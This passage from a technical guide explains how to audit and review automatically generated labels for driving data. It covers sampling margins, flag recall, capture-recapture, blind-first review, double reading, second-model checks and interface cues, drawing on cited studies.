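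For the same reason, a low correction rate is hard to interpret. Suppose a flag rule sends reviewers 50,000 of 1,000,000 outputs, and they correct 1,000 of those 50,000, or 2%. Three different situations could produce that rate (the figures are invented).

| Situation | Errors in the queue | Corrected | Errors outside the queue | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good model | 1,250 | 1,000 | 300 | 550 |
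| Poor flag rule | 1,250 | 1,000 | 15,000 | 15,250 |
| Inattentive reviewers | 10,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 9,300 |

Rechecking some of the labels that reviewers approved would show which reviewers are inattentive, but a fleet would have to check unflagged outputs to find out whether its flag rule misses errors.

### Auditing the accepted outputs

The earlier model gets 20,000 of 1,000,000 outputs wrong. Suppose the flag rule sends reviewers 50,000 outputs, including 12,000 of the wrong ones. The company accepts the other 950,000 and does not yet know that 8,000 of them are wrong.

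The company draws 2,000 of the accepted outputs at random and has someone check them carefully. The sample should contain about 17 errors (2,000 × 8,000 / 950,000), which gives an estimated error rate of 0.85%. The usual 95% margin of error for a share p in a sample of n is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

or about 0.4 percentage points here. The size of the pool hardly matters, so 2,000 checks would give nearly the same margin for 95 million accepted outputs.

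The estimate scales up to about 8,100 errors in 950,000 outputs, give or take 3,800. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) advises against such simple margins when error rates are close to zero, and recommends an exact method. For 17 errors in 2,000, the exact range is 0.50% to 1.36%, or about 4,700 to 12,900 errors.

If the company spent its 2,000 checks on the outputs that an error finder ranks as most suspicious, it would find more errors to fix, but as Klie and colleagues point out, its estimate of the error rate would be biased.

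They also recommend sampling whole images instead of single boxes, because the boxes in an image depend on each other. If fog has blurred one cyclist, it has probably blurred the others too. When each image has m boxes and the errors within an image have a correlation of ρ, a sample of n boxes gives the same precision as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent boxes. With 10 boxes per image and a ρ of 0.2, checking 2,000 boxes from 200 images gives the precision of about 710 independent checks, and the margin of error grows from 0.4 to about 0.7 points. It's better to spread the sample over many scenes.

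Auditors also need whole images to find missed objects, because they can find an unlabelled pedestrian only by searching the frame. Similarly, a dash-cam supplier must sample minutes of driving in which the camera recorded no event to count missed phone use. Both audits need the original images, which some public camera programmes must delete within a day.

When a company only needs to know whether a batch of labels is good enough to use, Klie and colleagues suggest acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing. Under one of their plans, the company checks 428 labels from a batch of 1,000 and rejects the batch if more than 8 are wrong. A batch with 1% errors passes at least 99% of the time, and one with 3% errors passes at most 10% of the time. Checking labels one by one and stopping as soon as the result is clear requires fewer checks. On a text dataset with errors in 6.4% of its sentences,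 this took about 92 checks on average, while estimating the error rate under the same strict standard would have taken at least 803. But acceptance sampling gives only a pass or a fail, so a company can't use it to count the accepted errors, which it needs to calculate flag recall.

### From the audit to flag recall

To calculate flag recall, the company also needs the number of errors in the queue. It can't count only the corrections, because reviewers approve some errors. In the example, they correct 9,600 errors and approve 2,400. Using the corrections alone would put flag recall at 9,600 / (9,600 + 8,100), or 54%.

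So the company should also audit the outputs that reviewers approved. If reviewers changed no correct labels, there are 40,400 of these. A random sample of 1,000 should contain about 59 errors, which implies about 2,400 in total. The queue therefore held about 12,000 errors, and reviewers caught 80% of them. Flag recall is 12,000 / (12,000 + 8,100), or 60%. The company can then use these measured values in the formula for the errors that remain after review. It should audit some of the corrections too, in case reviewers changed correct labels.

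The estimate of flag recall is much less certain than the 0.4-point margin suggests. If the accepted outputs contain between 4,700 and 12,900 errors, flag recall could be anywhere from 48% to 72%, even if the company knew the exact number of errors in the queue. To roughly halve that range, the company would have to check about four times as many accepted outputs. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) similarly criticizes sellers of software that finds relevant documents for lawsuits for quoting a sample's margin of error as if it applied to recall.

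A good flag rule makes flag recall harder to measure because the audit finds few errors. In the cancer example, the biopsies found 5 cancers among 40 patients with normal scans, which put the scan's estimated detection rate at 57%. The estimate would have been 77% if they had found 2 cancers, 87% with 1, and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers conclude that standard corrections are inadequate when so few cases are missed. A company whose audit finds few errors should publish a range for flag recall and the number of errors behind it, or check more outputs.

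### Rare road users

A random sample contains few examples of anything rare. If the 950,000 accepted outputs include only 5,000 cyclists, a random sample of 2,000 would contain about 10 of them, too few to tell whether the model labels cyclists well. In stratified sampling, the company divides the outputs into groups, called strata, and decides how many to draw from each. The table shows what each kind of sample should contain, using invented error rates that produce the same total of 8,000 errors.

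| Model's label | Accepted outputs | Share wrong | In a simple random sample | In a stratified sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 900,000 | 0.6% | 1,895 items, 11 errors | 1,200 items, 7 errors |
| Pedestrian | 45,000 | 4% | 95 items, 4 errors | 400 items, 16 errors |
| Cyclist | 5,000 | 16% | 10 items, 2 errors | 400 items, 64 errors |

The stratified sample measures the error rate for cyclists to within about 4 points and the overall rate to within about 0.4 points. To get the overall rate, the company has to multiply each group's error rate by its size, add up the results, which gives about 7,900 errors, and divide by the combined size of the groups. Dividing the 87 errors found by the sample size of 2,000 would give a rate of 4.4%, about five times too high.

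The groups are based on the model's labels because nobody knows the true classes in advance, so a cyclist whom the model labelled "pedestrian" is in the pedestrian group. For missed objects, the company could group frames by time of day, weather or place, and report the results by distance. In *FogDrive* (2026), a simulated driving dataset, automatic labels covered 99.9% of the vehicles within about 20 metres but only 72.0% of those roughly 70 to 100 metres away. The average was 87.8%.

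An audit may also find no errors in a group. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding none in n independent checks is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is therefore about 3/n. If an auditor checks the labels of 300 e-scooter riders and all are right, the error rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing that it is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 checks with no errors.

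### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Two reviewers can also provide an estimate of how many errors neither of them found. Suppose they search the same images separately. Anna finds 80 errors, Ben finds 70, and 56 appear on both lists. Ben found 56 of Anna's 80, or 70%. If he finds 70% of all errors, then his 70 errors imply a total of 100. In general,

N = n₁n₂/m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each person found and m is the number they have in common. Anna and Ben found 94 different errors between them, so about 6 remain.

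This method is called capture-recapture, and biologists use it to estimate animal populations from how many marked animals they catch again. It works only if every error is equally easy to find and one reviewer's finds don't depend on the other's. In practice, some errors are much harder to see. Suppose there are 200 errors, and each reviewer finds 70% of the 100 easy ones and 10% of the 100 hard ones. Each finds 80, and they have about 50 in common (49 easy and 1 hard), so together they find 110. The formula estimates 128 errors in total. The reviewers would conclude that they had missed 18 errors when they had missed 90.

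Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, tested the method on NASA professionals' inspections of software specifications with known defects. With fewer than four inspectors, none of the versions they tried was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low. For four or more inspectors, they recommend a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others.

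Showing both reviewers the same pre-labels would probably make the estimate worse, since they would tend to approve the same mistakes. A company can't detect this from two reviewers' counts alone. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of disease records, recommends at least three sources because checking whether two are independent requires a third. The estimate can also be too high, such as when Anna concentrates on the left of each image and Ben on the right. But where reviewers tend to miss the same objects, as they probably do with small and distant ones, a company should treat the result as a minimum.

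### The CROWD audit

Alam and colleagues also audited the automatic object labels in CROWD. They drew 480 frames, 40 from each of 12 combinations of continent and time of day, with at most one frame per YouTube video. One of the three authors reviewed every frame with the detector's boxes already on it. The frames showed only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.7, the threshold the team uses in its own analyses. The reviewer marked each box as right or wrong and drew a new box around any road user, traffic light or stop sign without one.

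The reviewer judged all 1,296 boxes correct and found 423 missed objects, which a review of the boxes alone would not have caught. Precision was therefore 100%, and recall was 75% (1,296 of 1,719), with a 95% range of 72% to 79%.

Recall was 83% for cars, 77% for people, 60% for trucks, 58% for motorcycles and 31% for traffic lights. It was also 83% for bicycles, but that is 5 out of 6, too few to show much about how well the detector finds cyclists. Half of the frames were shot at night, although only about 14% of the videos contain any night driving, so the 75% recall may not hold for the whole dataset. Some of the 423 objects may also have had boxes that scored below 0.7.

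The perfect precision deserves some suspicion. By the 3/n rule, finding no errors in 1,296 boxes puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 0.2%, but only if the reviewer would have noticed every wrong box. If she would have noticed half, the limit doubles. Alam and colleagues acknowledge that showing the boxes can make a reviewer accept them too readily. In their separate check of object tracks, a reviewer watched short videos of 118 tracked objects, again at a confidence of 0.7, and found that 2 (1.7%) weren't road users. If 1.7% of the 1,296 boxes were false too, there would be about 22 false boxes. The samples aren't directly comparable, since a false track may last only a few seconds and so appear in few frames, but finding no false boxes still seems a little unlikely.

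The recall figure could also be too high, because the reviewer had to spot the missed objects herself, and any she overlooked aren't among the 423.

### Blind and careful audit labels

The model's answer can sway an auditor like any other reviewer, so she should label blind, marking every object on an image without boxes before she compares her labels with the model's. Alam and colleagues used blind labels in another part of their audit. Someone who had not added the video labelled 225 stretches of driving as day or night without seeing the existing labels, and agreed with all of them. Blind agreement is much better evidence that the labels are right, although day and night are easier to judge than a half-hidden motorcycle.

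Audit labeling also has to be more careful than routine labeling, which can miss many objects. When Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues rechecked 97 KITTI images, they added 430 boxes and removed 41. All but five of the added boxes marked cars, mostly ones partly hidden, far away or cut off by the edge of the picture.

Checking this carefully takes longer. In Penquitt and colleagues' study, annotators spent a total of about 125 seconds per box deciding whether it contained a pedestrian, compared with 38 seconds for the single-question method that introduced hundreds of errors. At those speeds, 2,000 boxes would take about 70 hours instead of 21. The company shouldn't save time by checking flagged outputs carefully and accepted ones quickly. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better check for a test's positive results than for its negative ones makes the test look more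 accurate than it is.

### When the auditor is wrong

Even a careful auditor makes mistakes, and when errors are rare, her false alarms can matter more than her misses. Suppose she catches 90% of wrong labels and wrongly rejects 0.5% of right ones. In the sample of 2,000 accepted outputs, she would report about 15 real errors and 10 false ones. The estimated error rate would be 1.25%, when the true rate is 0.84%. If the company knows how reliable she is, it can correct for this. With q as the rate she reports, c as her catch rate and f as the share of right labels she rejects, the true rate is

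(q − f)/(c − f),

which here is (1.25% − 0.5%) / (90% − 0.5%), or 0.84%.

Usually the company won't know c and f that precisely, so it also needs other people to check her work. Rechecking the 25 labels she rejected takes little time and would remove most of the false alarms. But rechecking only those would bring back verification bias, because nobody would look for the one or two errors she missed. Someone else should also blindly label a random sample of the 1,975 she passed.

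Two auditors may still disagree about what an image shows. In *Attribution Gaps in Zero-Training LLM+OVOD Pipelines* (2026), two people judged whether a detector's apparent mistakes on everyday photographs were really objects that the labels had left out. The share of apparent mistakes judged to be unlabeled objects was 63.5% if both people had to agree and 75.1% if one was enough. A company can calculate both figures for its own audit and report them as a range.

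The company can also ask the auditors to discuss their disagreements, as in *GateTrace* (2026), which measures how well tracking software records pedestrians crossing a line in crowded video. Two annotators both supported 64 of 88 sampled crossings at first and 79 after discussion. For the crossings with poor visibility, the number rose from 18 to 25 out of 34. Some of those changes probably corrected oversights, but one annotator may also have persuaded the other. The company should keep the original answers, since only those are independent, and count cases that remain unclear separately from those judged right or wrong.

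## Getting independent judgements at an affordable cost

An auditor who labels an image without seeing the model's label can't copy the model's mistake, but she can still make the same mistake on her own. The more often that happens, the less a second judgement adds.

### What independence means

Two judges are independent if, given the truth, an error by one doesn't make an error by the other more likely. "Given the truth" matters because two good judges agree most of the time by both being right, so their independence depends on whether they make errors on the same items.

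Suppose two reviewers check the same wrong labels and each misses a share q of them. If their misses are independent, the share missed by both is q², or 4% when q is 20%.

To allow for correlated misses, score each error 1 for a reviewer who misses it and 0 for one who catches it. Each reviewer's scores have an average of q and a variance of q(1 − q). The two scores multiply to 1 only when both reviewers miss the error, so the average product is the share that both miss, b. The covariance is then b − q², and dividing it by the variance gives the correlation, k. Rearranging gives

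b = q² + kq(1 − q).

With q at 20% and k at 0.5, both reviewers miss 4% + 8%, or 12%, of wrong labels. Out of 1,000 wrong labels, one reviewer alone would miss 200. Adding an independent second reviewer would reduce the misses to 40, but adding one with k at 0.5 would reduce them only to 120.

k can be high even when reviewers don't influence each other. In the capture-recapture example, Anna and Ben worked separately, and each found 70% of the easy errors and 10% of the hard ones. Each missed 60% of the errors overall, so if their misses were independent, both would have missed the same 36%. They both missed the same 45%, which makes k about 0.38. Hiding their answers from each other prevents copying, but both can still miss an error because a cyclist is distant and hard to see.

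The same reasoning applies to a person and a model, whose miss rates usually differ. For miss rates q₁ and q₂,

b = q₁q₂ + k√(q₁(1 − q₁)q₂(1 − q₂)).

If a model misses 20% of pedestrians and a person searching unaided misses 10%, they both miss the same 2% of pedestrians when their errors are independent, and the same 8% when k is 0.5. In the second case, the model also misses most of the pedestrians that the person misses.

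Measured correlations are often substantial. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) found correlations close to 0.6 even between the most different neural networks trained on simple image collections. Training the networks to make different errors could reduce the average correlation to zero, but made each network less accurate. On driving data, the results of Cao and colleagues imply a k of about 0.4 between the camera and lidar detectors. The two detectors missed the same 31% of objects, compared with the 21% expected if they had the same miss rates but were independent.

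People and models may share fewer errors. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) describes error consistency, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as their accuracies predict by chance, and at most 1. For two equally accurate judges, it equals k. *LAION-C* (2025) reports values of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and vision models, on images chosen to be unlike the models' training data. If these values held for road images and each judge missed 20%, they would both miss the same 6% to 11%.

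### Judging first, then seeing the model's answer

In a blind-first design, the reviewer labels the image before seeing the model's label. The software then reveals the model's label, and she can keep or change her answer. She settles most conflicts herself and passes doubtful ones to a colleague.

The experiments on this design involved medical and general tasks, not driving. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), people looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some had to answer before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Designs like these are called cognitive forcing, because they push people to think before they accept advice. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33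 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs.

Two later experiments used written cases. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people judged defendants from witness statements. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026), trainee teachers received classroom problems with AI advice, half of it deliberately misleading. The table shows how often people's final answers were right when the AI was wrong.

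| Experiment | Judged first | Saw the AI's answer first |
|---|---|---|
| *To Trust or to Think* (all three forcing designs) | 27% | 8% |
| Fogliato and colleagues (findings with little expected disagreement) | 66% | 62% |
| Agudo and colleagues (first experiment) | 43% | 37% |
| Yan | 54% | 37% |

Judging first gave better results each time, but the advantage was statistically clear only in the first and last rows. The first row also combines three designs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of judging first.

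Seeing a wrong AI answer can mislead people even after they have given their own. On questions the AI got wrong, people in *To Trust or to Think* who had no AI were right 49% of the time, compared with 27% for those using the forcing designs. In a study by Agudo and colleagues, 66% of the people who judged first were right before they saw the AI's wrong assessment, and 43% were right afterwards. A company that has reviewers judge first should therefore store their first answers permanently, since a revised answer is no longer independent.

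By contrast, the radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's, although the AI was more accurate (94% compared with 90%). In Agudo and colleagues' experiment, the AI was correct in two cases. Of the people who judged without help, 35% got both of these right, compared with 63% of those who had already seen the AI's assessment. A blind label can therefore be less accurate than an assisted one, so somebody has to check the conflicts before the company uses blind labels to evaluate the model.

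Some tests have not found a benefit. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 70 doctors. Diagnostic scores averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the doctor did, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors without AI scored 75%.

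Everett and colleagues also found that the AI anchored on the doctors' answers, even though its instructions told it to analyse the case independently. When it received the doctor's answers along with the case, its own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it answered first. A developer can avoid this by running the labelling model and saving its output before anyone starts to label.

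A cheaper variant shows the model's answer only when it conflicts with the reviewer's. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* with 86 people who decided whether two photographs showed the same person. When the AI was wrong and its answer conflicted with theirs, they kept their own correct answer 84% of the time. But in 26% of the cases the AI got wrong, their first answer was wrong too, so no conflict prompted a second look. As a result, people shared the AI's mistake slightly more often than when they saw its answer from the start (2.8% of all cases compared with 2.1%). With only two possible answers, a person and an AI that are both wrong always agree. Road labels have more classes, so more mistakes would show up as conflicts, but a pedestrian missed by both the reviewer and the model would not.

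It is uncertain how much longer reviewers take when they judge before seeing the AI's output. The radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray in either order, while the doctors took 688 seconds per case when they went first and 631 when the AI did. In both experiments, people had to write or select a full answer in either order. A road labeller who approves a pre-label skips the drawing, so working blind will probably add more time for her.

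### Hiding some pre-labels at random

A company can instead keep pre-labels on most images and hide them on a random share, perhaps one in ten. The reviewer labels those images from scratch. Software compares her labels with the stored pre-labels, and a colleague settles the conflicts without knowing which label came from the model.

The screen must display a notice that the pre-labels are hidden. Otherwise the reviewer may assume that the model found nothing in an unmarked street, as people may have assumed about the unmarked letters in the experiment by Matzen and colleagues.

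The company also has to choose at random which pre-labels to hide. If it hid them only on difficult images, it couldn't tell whether reviewers did worse because they had no help or because the images were hard. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes an experiment that withholds AI advice on two of eight tasks, chosen at random for a similar reason. The paper examines how people respond to a system that sometimes gives no advice. A fleet should watch for side effects too, because reviewers who know that some pre-labels are missing may treat the remaining ones differently.

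Hiding some pre-labels lets a company measure how much the visible ones sway reviewers, as Penquitt and colleagues' comparison did for proposed classes. Suppose a model often labels distant cyclists "pedestrian", and reviewers approve that label 30% of the time when they see it but choose it only 12% of the time when they don't. Seeing the pre-label then raises their error rate by 18 percentage points. With 200 such cyclists in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about 8 points, so a company needs to hide many pre-labels to measure the effect for a rare class.

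This design keeps review costs low because most of the work stays fast, but it corrects few errors. Nine in ten images still go through ordinary review, and even in the remaining tenth, a mistake goes undetected if the model and the unaided reviewer both make it.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026), a driving benchmark, used blind answers in a similar way after labelling was complete. An annotator answered 365 randomly drawn questions about traffic scenes without seeing the official answers, and disagreed with three of them. That is an error rate of 0.8%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 2.4%. The check couldn't detect errors where the annotator and the official answer made the same mistake. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026) used a less independent check, in which a language model audited every question and people decided the borderline cases with the proposed answer highlighted on their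 screens.

### Two blind reviewers and an adjudicator

In double review, two people label the same item without seeing the model's answer or each other's. If they agree, the company accepts their label. If they disagree, a third person, the adjudicator, compares the two answers and decides. The process misses errors that both reviewers make and the adjudicator's mistakes.

The largest body of evidence comes from breast screening. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, studied 1.1 million women in England whose scans two readers had examined. At some centres the second reader could see the first reader's decision. When the first reader had recalled a woman attending for the first time for more tests, the second reader also recalled her 75% of the time if the first decision was visible and 70% of the time if it wasn't. When the first reader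 had not recalled the woman, seeing that decision made no difference to the second reader's.

At most centres, only disagreements went to arbitration, so a second reader who went along with a mistaken recall also removed the chance that someone else would correct it. Centres with blind second readers recalled slightly fewer women (3.96% compared with 4.16%) and found about as many cancers. But Cooper and colleagues didn't assign centres at random, and the first readers at the blind centres also recalled fewer women, so blinding probably explains only part of the difference.

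When targets are rare, a second reader must check many cases to find each one the first reader missed. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 scans. First readers found 616 cancers, and blind second readers found another 82, or 12% of the total. Each additional cancer took about 1,200 extra readings, and the second readings led to 612 additional recalls overall. A hospital may well think this worthwhile, but a developer is unlikely to pay for 1,200 extra checks to correct one slightly misplaced box.

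Reviewers who look carefully and see the same thing can still disagree if the labels are poorly defined. In *BetterCheck* (2025), two people judged whether AI-written descriptions of driving images were correct, and agreed on only 50–80% of them, depending on the set. One reason was that a pick-up truck could count as a "vehicle", a "car" or a "truck". A clearer definition would prevent most disagreements of this kind, which an adjudicator would otherwise have to settle one at a time.

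Using more people per scene is affordable when a driving dataset is small. For *WaymoQA* (2025), at least three annotators answered questions about each scene, and three other people verified the results. The dataset uses manual answers partly because model-generated ones might reinforce the models' biases. The verifiers flagged 34% of the items at first and none after revisions, though they could still have shared a mistake.

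### Separating finding from classifying

Another way to keep judgements independent is to give people different parts of the task. One person marks every road user in the bare image with a point, without naming it, and someone else draws the boxes. Others then see one box at a time and choose from a list of classes with no suggested answer, and the majority decides. The person who found the road users can't influence how they are classified, because that person never named them. Penquitt and colleagues used a staged procedure like this, although their usual class question included a suggested answer.

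The first stage is the weak point because classifiers only label objects that a finder has marked. If the finder misses 15% of objects and the classifiers get 5% of the rest wrong, about 19% of objects are missing or misclassified. Perfect classifiers would only reduce that to 15%. Adding a second blind finder who also misses 15%, with a k of 0.5, would reduce the missing objects to 8.6% and the total to about 13%. A company that can afford one more person should probably hire a second finder.

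Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *From Seeing to Reporting*, found a similar division in the errors of vision-language models that had to click on the right item on a screen. Some clicks missed because no model proposed the right place, and others because the system didn't choose it from the proposals. With three models and a simple vote, 12.3% of 600 clicks missed. A better way of choosing among the same proposals cut that to 9.3%, but no way of choosing could recover an item that none of the models had located.

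### What a fixed budget buys

In the earlier example, reviewers check 50,000 flagged outputs, 12,000 of them wrong, and correct 80% of those errors. At 10 seconds per output, this takes about 139 hours. If the company moves a fifth of that time, about 28 hours, to independent judgements, it can choose among the designs below. The assumed times are 25 seconds for a blind label and 10 seconds to settle a conflict, which happens on one item in five. For the split task, they are 10 seconds to find an object, 7 seconds to draw its box and 4 seconds for each of three class answers.

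| Design | Seconds per item | Items in 28 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review of a pre-label | 10 | 10,000 |
| One blind label | 25 | 4,000 |
| Blind label, then a second look at conflicts | 27 | 3,700 |
| Split task with three classifiers | 29 | 3,400 |
| Two blind labels and an adjudicator | 52 | 1,900 |

The simplest option uses 4,000 blind labels. The company uses 2,000 of them on a sample of the 950,000 outputs that the flag rule accepted. That sample should contain about 17 errors, enough for the rough estimate of flag recall calculated earlier. The other 2,000 labels go to a sample of flagged outputs that reviewers also check in the ordinary way. Those outputs should contain about 480 errors, and if ordinary review corrected 384 of them, the catch rate is 80%, give or take 4 points.

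The price is that 10,000 flagged outputs now go unreviewed.

| | All time on the queue | A fifth on blind labels |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged outputs reviewed | 50,000 | 40,000 |
| Errors corrected by ordinary review | 9,600 | 7,680 |
| Further errors found by blind labels | 0 | about 110 |
| Errors left | 10,400 | about 12,200 |

So the company accepts about 1,800 more errors in this batch to learn its flag recall and catch rate. The loss is smaller if it skips the least suspicious flagged outputs instead of a random fifth. If those 10,000 contained 800 errors instead of 2,400, reviewers would miss out on 640 corrections instead of 1,920. These figures also assume the blind labels are right, so in practice the company would need to set aside some time to check conflicts.

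Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what the company does next. If the labels show a flag recall of 60% and engineers raise it to 80%, each later batch will contain 3,200 fewer errors after full review, which more than makes up for the loss. If the labels only confirm what everyone already believed, the company gains reassurance but doesn't recover the loss. The company could reasonably spend a fifth of the time on blind labelling after a change to the model or the flag rule, and much less in between. Even a fiftieth of the time produces 400 blind labels per batch, or 4,000 over ten batches.

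Checking these 4,000 labels would not reveal objects the model missed, because reviewers would have to search whole images to find them. At four minutes per image, they could search about 400 images in 28 hours. If each image showed ten road users and the model had missed 10% of them, the reviewers could find up to 400 missed objects.

### Can a second model replace the second person?

A second model costs far less than a second person and can check every output without seeing the first answer. In *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026), three models from different companies answered yes/no questions about images, with the stored label and each other's answers hidden. In a sample that the author had checked by hand, they contradicted 35 of 37 wrong labels. They also contradicted 12 of 45 correct labels on questions the model under test had got wrong. Letting the three models overwrite labels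 would have fixed nearly all the wrong ones, but it would also have replaced some of the correct labels that the model under test most needed to learn from.

The second model should differ from the first. Shi and colleagues found that a different, cheaper model caught 61% of what OpenAI's GPT-6.1 missed, while running GPT-6.1 again caught only 17%. The other model also flagged more items, which leaves more false alarms for someone to check.

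Even quite different models can share mistakes, though. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised text-grading model, so using one to back up the other gained little. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 models disagreed with the human answer on 38 questions in one of three text datasets. If their errors had been independent, this should have happened less than once. Some of those questions may be hard or ambiguous, which would produce the same pattern.

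Shared mistakes also make a model look better than it is. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a model used as a judge overstates the accuracy of weaker models, because it marks their wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same ones. The effect was strongest for models from the same company or family. According to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), statistical methods that estimate accuracy from agreement alone fail when models share errors, because they typically assume that errors are independent given the truth.

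Accuracy matters as well as independence. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports a test in which AI replaced the first of two readers. The human second readers were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI as one from a person, so they weren't deferring to it. The final decisions were still less accurate with the AI, which had made more mistakes than the human first readers. The test involved only 220 women and four second readers, and a better AI could reverse the result.

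A second model can therefore do much of the second person's work of finding disagreements, especially across the outputs that nobody would otherwise check. But it can't establish how many errors the two models share, so the company still needs people to label a random sample without seeing the models' labels. If the first model mislabelled 480 items in that sample and the second made the same mistake on 290 of them, comparing the two models would reveal at most 190 of the first model's errors, or about 40%.

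## Directing and testing reviewers' attention

Blind labeling takes too long to use on everything, so most reviewers will still see the model's pre-labels. But a company can change where those reviewers look and plant known errors to measure how many they catch.

### Colouring boxes by uncertainty

Because a confidence score doesn't show whether a box is well placed, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues used a detector that also estimates its uncertainty about the position of each edge. They calibrated these estimates, scaled them to the size of the box and averaged them into one number. They then coloured the box's border on the screen from blue (certain) to red (uncertain).

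The researchers randomly assigned 120 crowdworkers to review boxes with or without the colours, 60 in each group. Each worker corrected the boxes on 15 KITTI images, for 1,800 trials, but couldn't change the class labels. The researchers asked workers who saw the colours to pay particular attention to red boxes and still check the rest. They then compared the results with their own careful relabelling.

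| | Mean IoU | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's boxes | 86.9% | – |
| Reviewed without colours | 88.28% | 26.69 |
| Reviewed with colours | 88.98% | 24.76 |

People improved the detector's boxes by about 1.4 points without colours and 2.1 points with them. The improvement was about 50% larger with colours, but the difference is small in absolute terms. If all the error were a sideways shift, a box around a car 100 pixels wide would be off by 6.2 pixels without colours and 5.8 pixels with them.

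The colours changed which boxes people edited. Without them, people were less likely to edit a box the more uncertain the detector was about it, perhaps because uncertain boxes often surround half-hidden objects whose edges are hard to see. With colours, people were more likely to edit the uncertain boxes. For each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the uncertainty, the odds of an edit fell by 36% without colours and rose by 33% with them.

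The evidence for better and faster work is weaker. The main tests were one-sided, so they could show a benefit but not harm. A two-sided test of the time saved gave a p-value of 0.086, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. When the researchers controlled for the quality of the detector's original boxes, the gain in IoU shrank from 0.70 to 0.40 points and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.136). This suggests that the group with colours happened to start with slightly better boxes. On medium and difficult images, a gain of 0.55 points remained significant with the same control (p = 0.040), but there was no clear benefit on easy images.

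Colours can't reveal a pedestrian the detector missed, because there is no box to colour. The trial also can't show whether the colours affected how likely people were to notice such a pedestrian, since it scored only the boxes the detector had drawn.

A blue border may also discourage checking. Reviewers who saw the colours edited fewer of the low-uncertainty boxes, which saves time if the uncertainty estimates are good but misses errors if the detector assigns low uncertainty to a wrong box. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues suggest regularly asking reviewers to check some blue boxes and tracking how often they correct them. Their sessions lasted about 20 minutes, so it is unknown whether reviewers would start to ignore blue boxes after weeks of work.

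A company shouldn't judge a new review screen by speed or by how reviewers feel about it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display for checking the work of AI agents. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but weren't meaningfully more accurate.

### Wording the warning

Dash-cam software could label an event "phone use" or "possible phone use", and could also show a message on clips where it found nothing. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested similar choices with breast X-rays. In four experiments, 152 people without medical expertise each looked for cancers in 300 images, 30 of which contained one. A simulated aid flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and wrongly flagged 90 of the 270 images without cancer.

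The flag read "Cancer Present" in two experiments and "Cancer Likely" in the other two. For each wording, unflagged images had no message in one experiment and the opposite message ("Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely") in the other.

People missed more cancers when every image carried a message. Their miss rate also rose more sharply when the aid failed to flag a cancer, meaning they depended on it more. This dependence was stronger with the word "present" than with "likely". Even so, people missed the fewest cancers overall when the aid displayed "Cancer Present" on flagged images and nothing on the rest.

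Wrong flags led to more false alarms, but the overall false-alarm rate didn't differ clearly between the four versions. People reported a cancer in 15.5–16.9% of images, although only 10% contained one. They must therefore have wrongly reported at least 6–8% of the clean images, and more if they missed any cancers.

Patterson and Kunar ran the four versions as separate experiments, so differences between the groups may explain part of the result. When only flagged images carried a message ("Cancer Likely"), people also missed more of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones, and the researchers couldn't explain why. The finding about messages on every image seems more useful for driving data, because it suggests that a green tick on an unflagged street scene could make reviewers less likely to search for an unlabelled cyclist. Similarly, a labelling tool might work better if it coloured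 only the uncertain boxes, but no published trial appears to have tested this.

### Adding known targets

Planting known targets among the real ones makes targets less rare, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, with students who searched for a letter T among L-shapes. In the first experiment, 102 people searched 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. In another block, the researchers added 50 displays with feedback. Some people saw the added displays all together, and half of these contained a T. Others saw them scattered through the block as "probes", all containing a T, which raised the overall share of displays with a T from 10% to 25%. After each probe, a circle marked the T for three seconds.

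People found more of the real targets with either method. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, so they weren't just reporting targets more freely.

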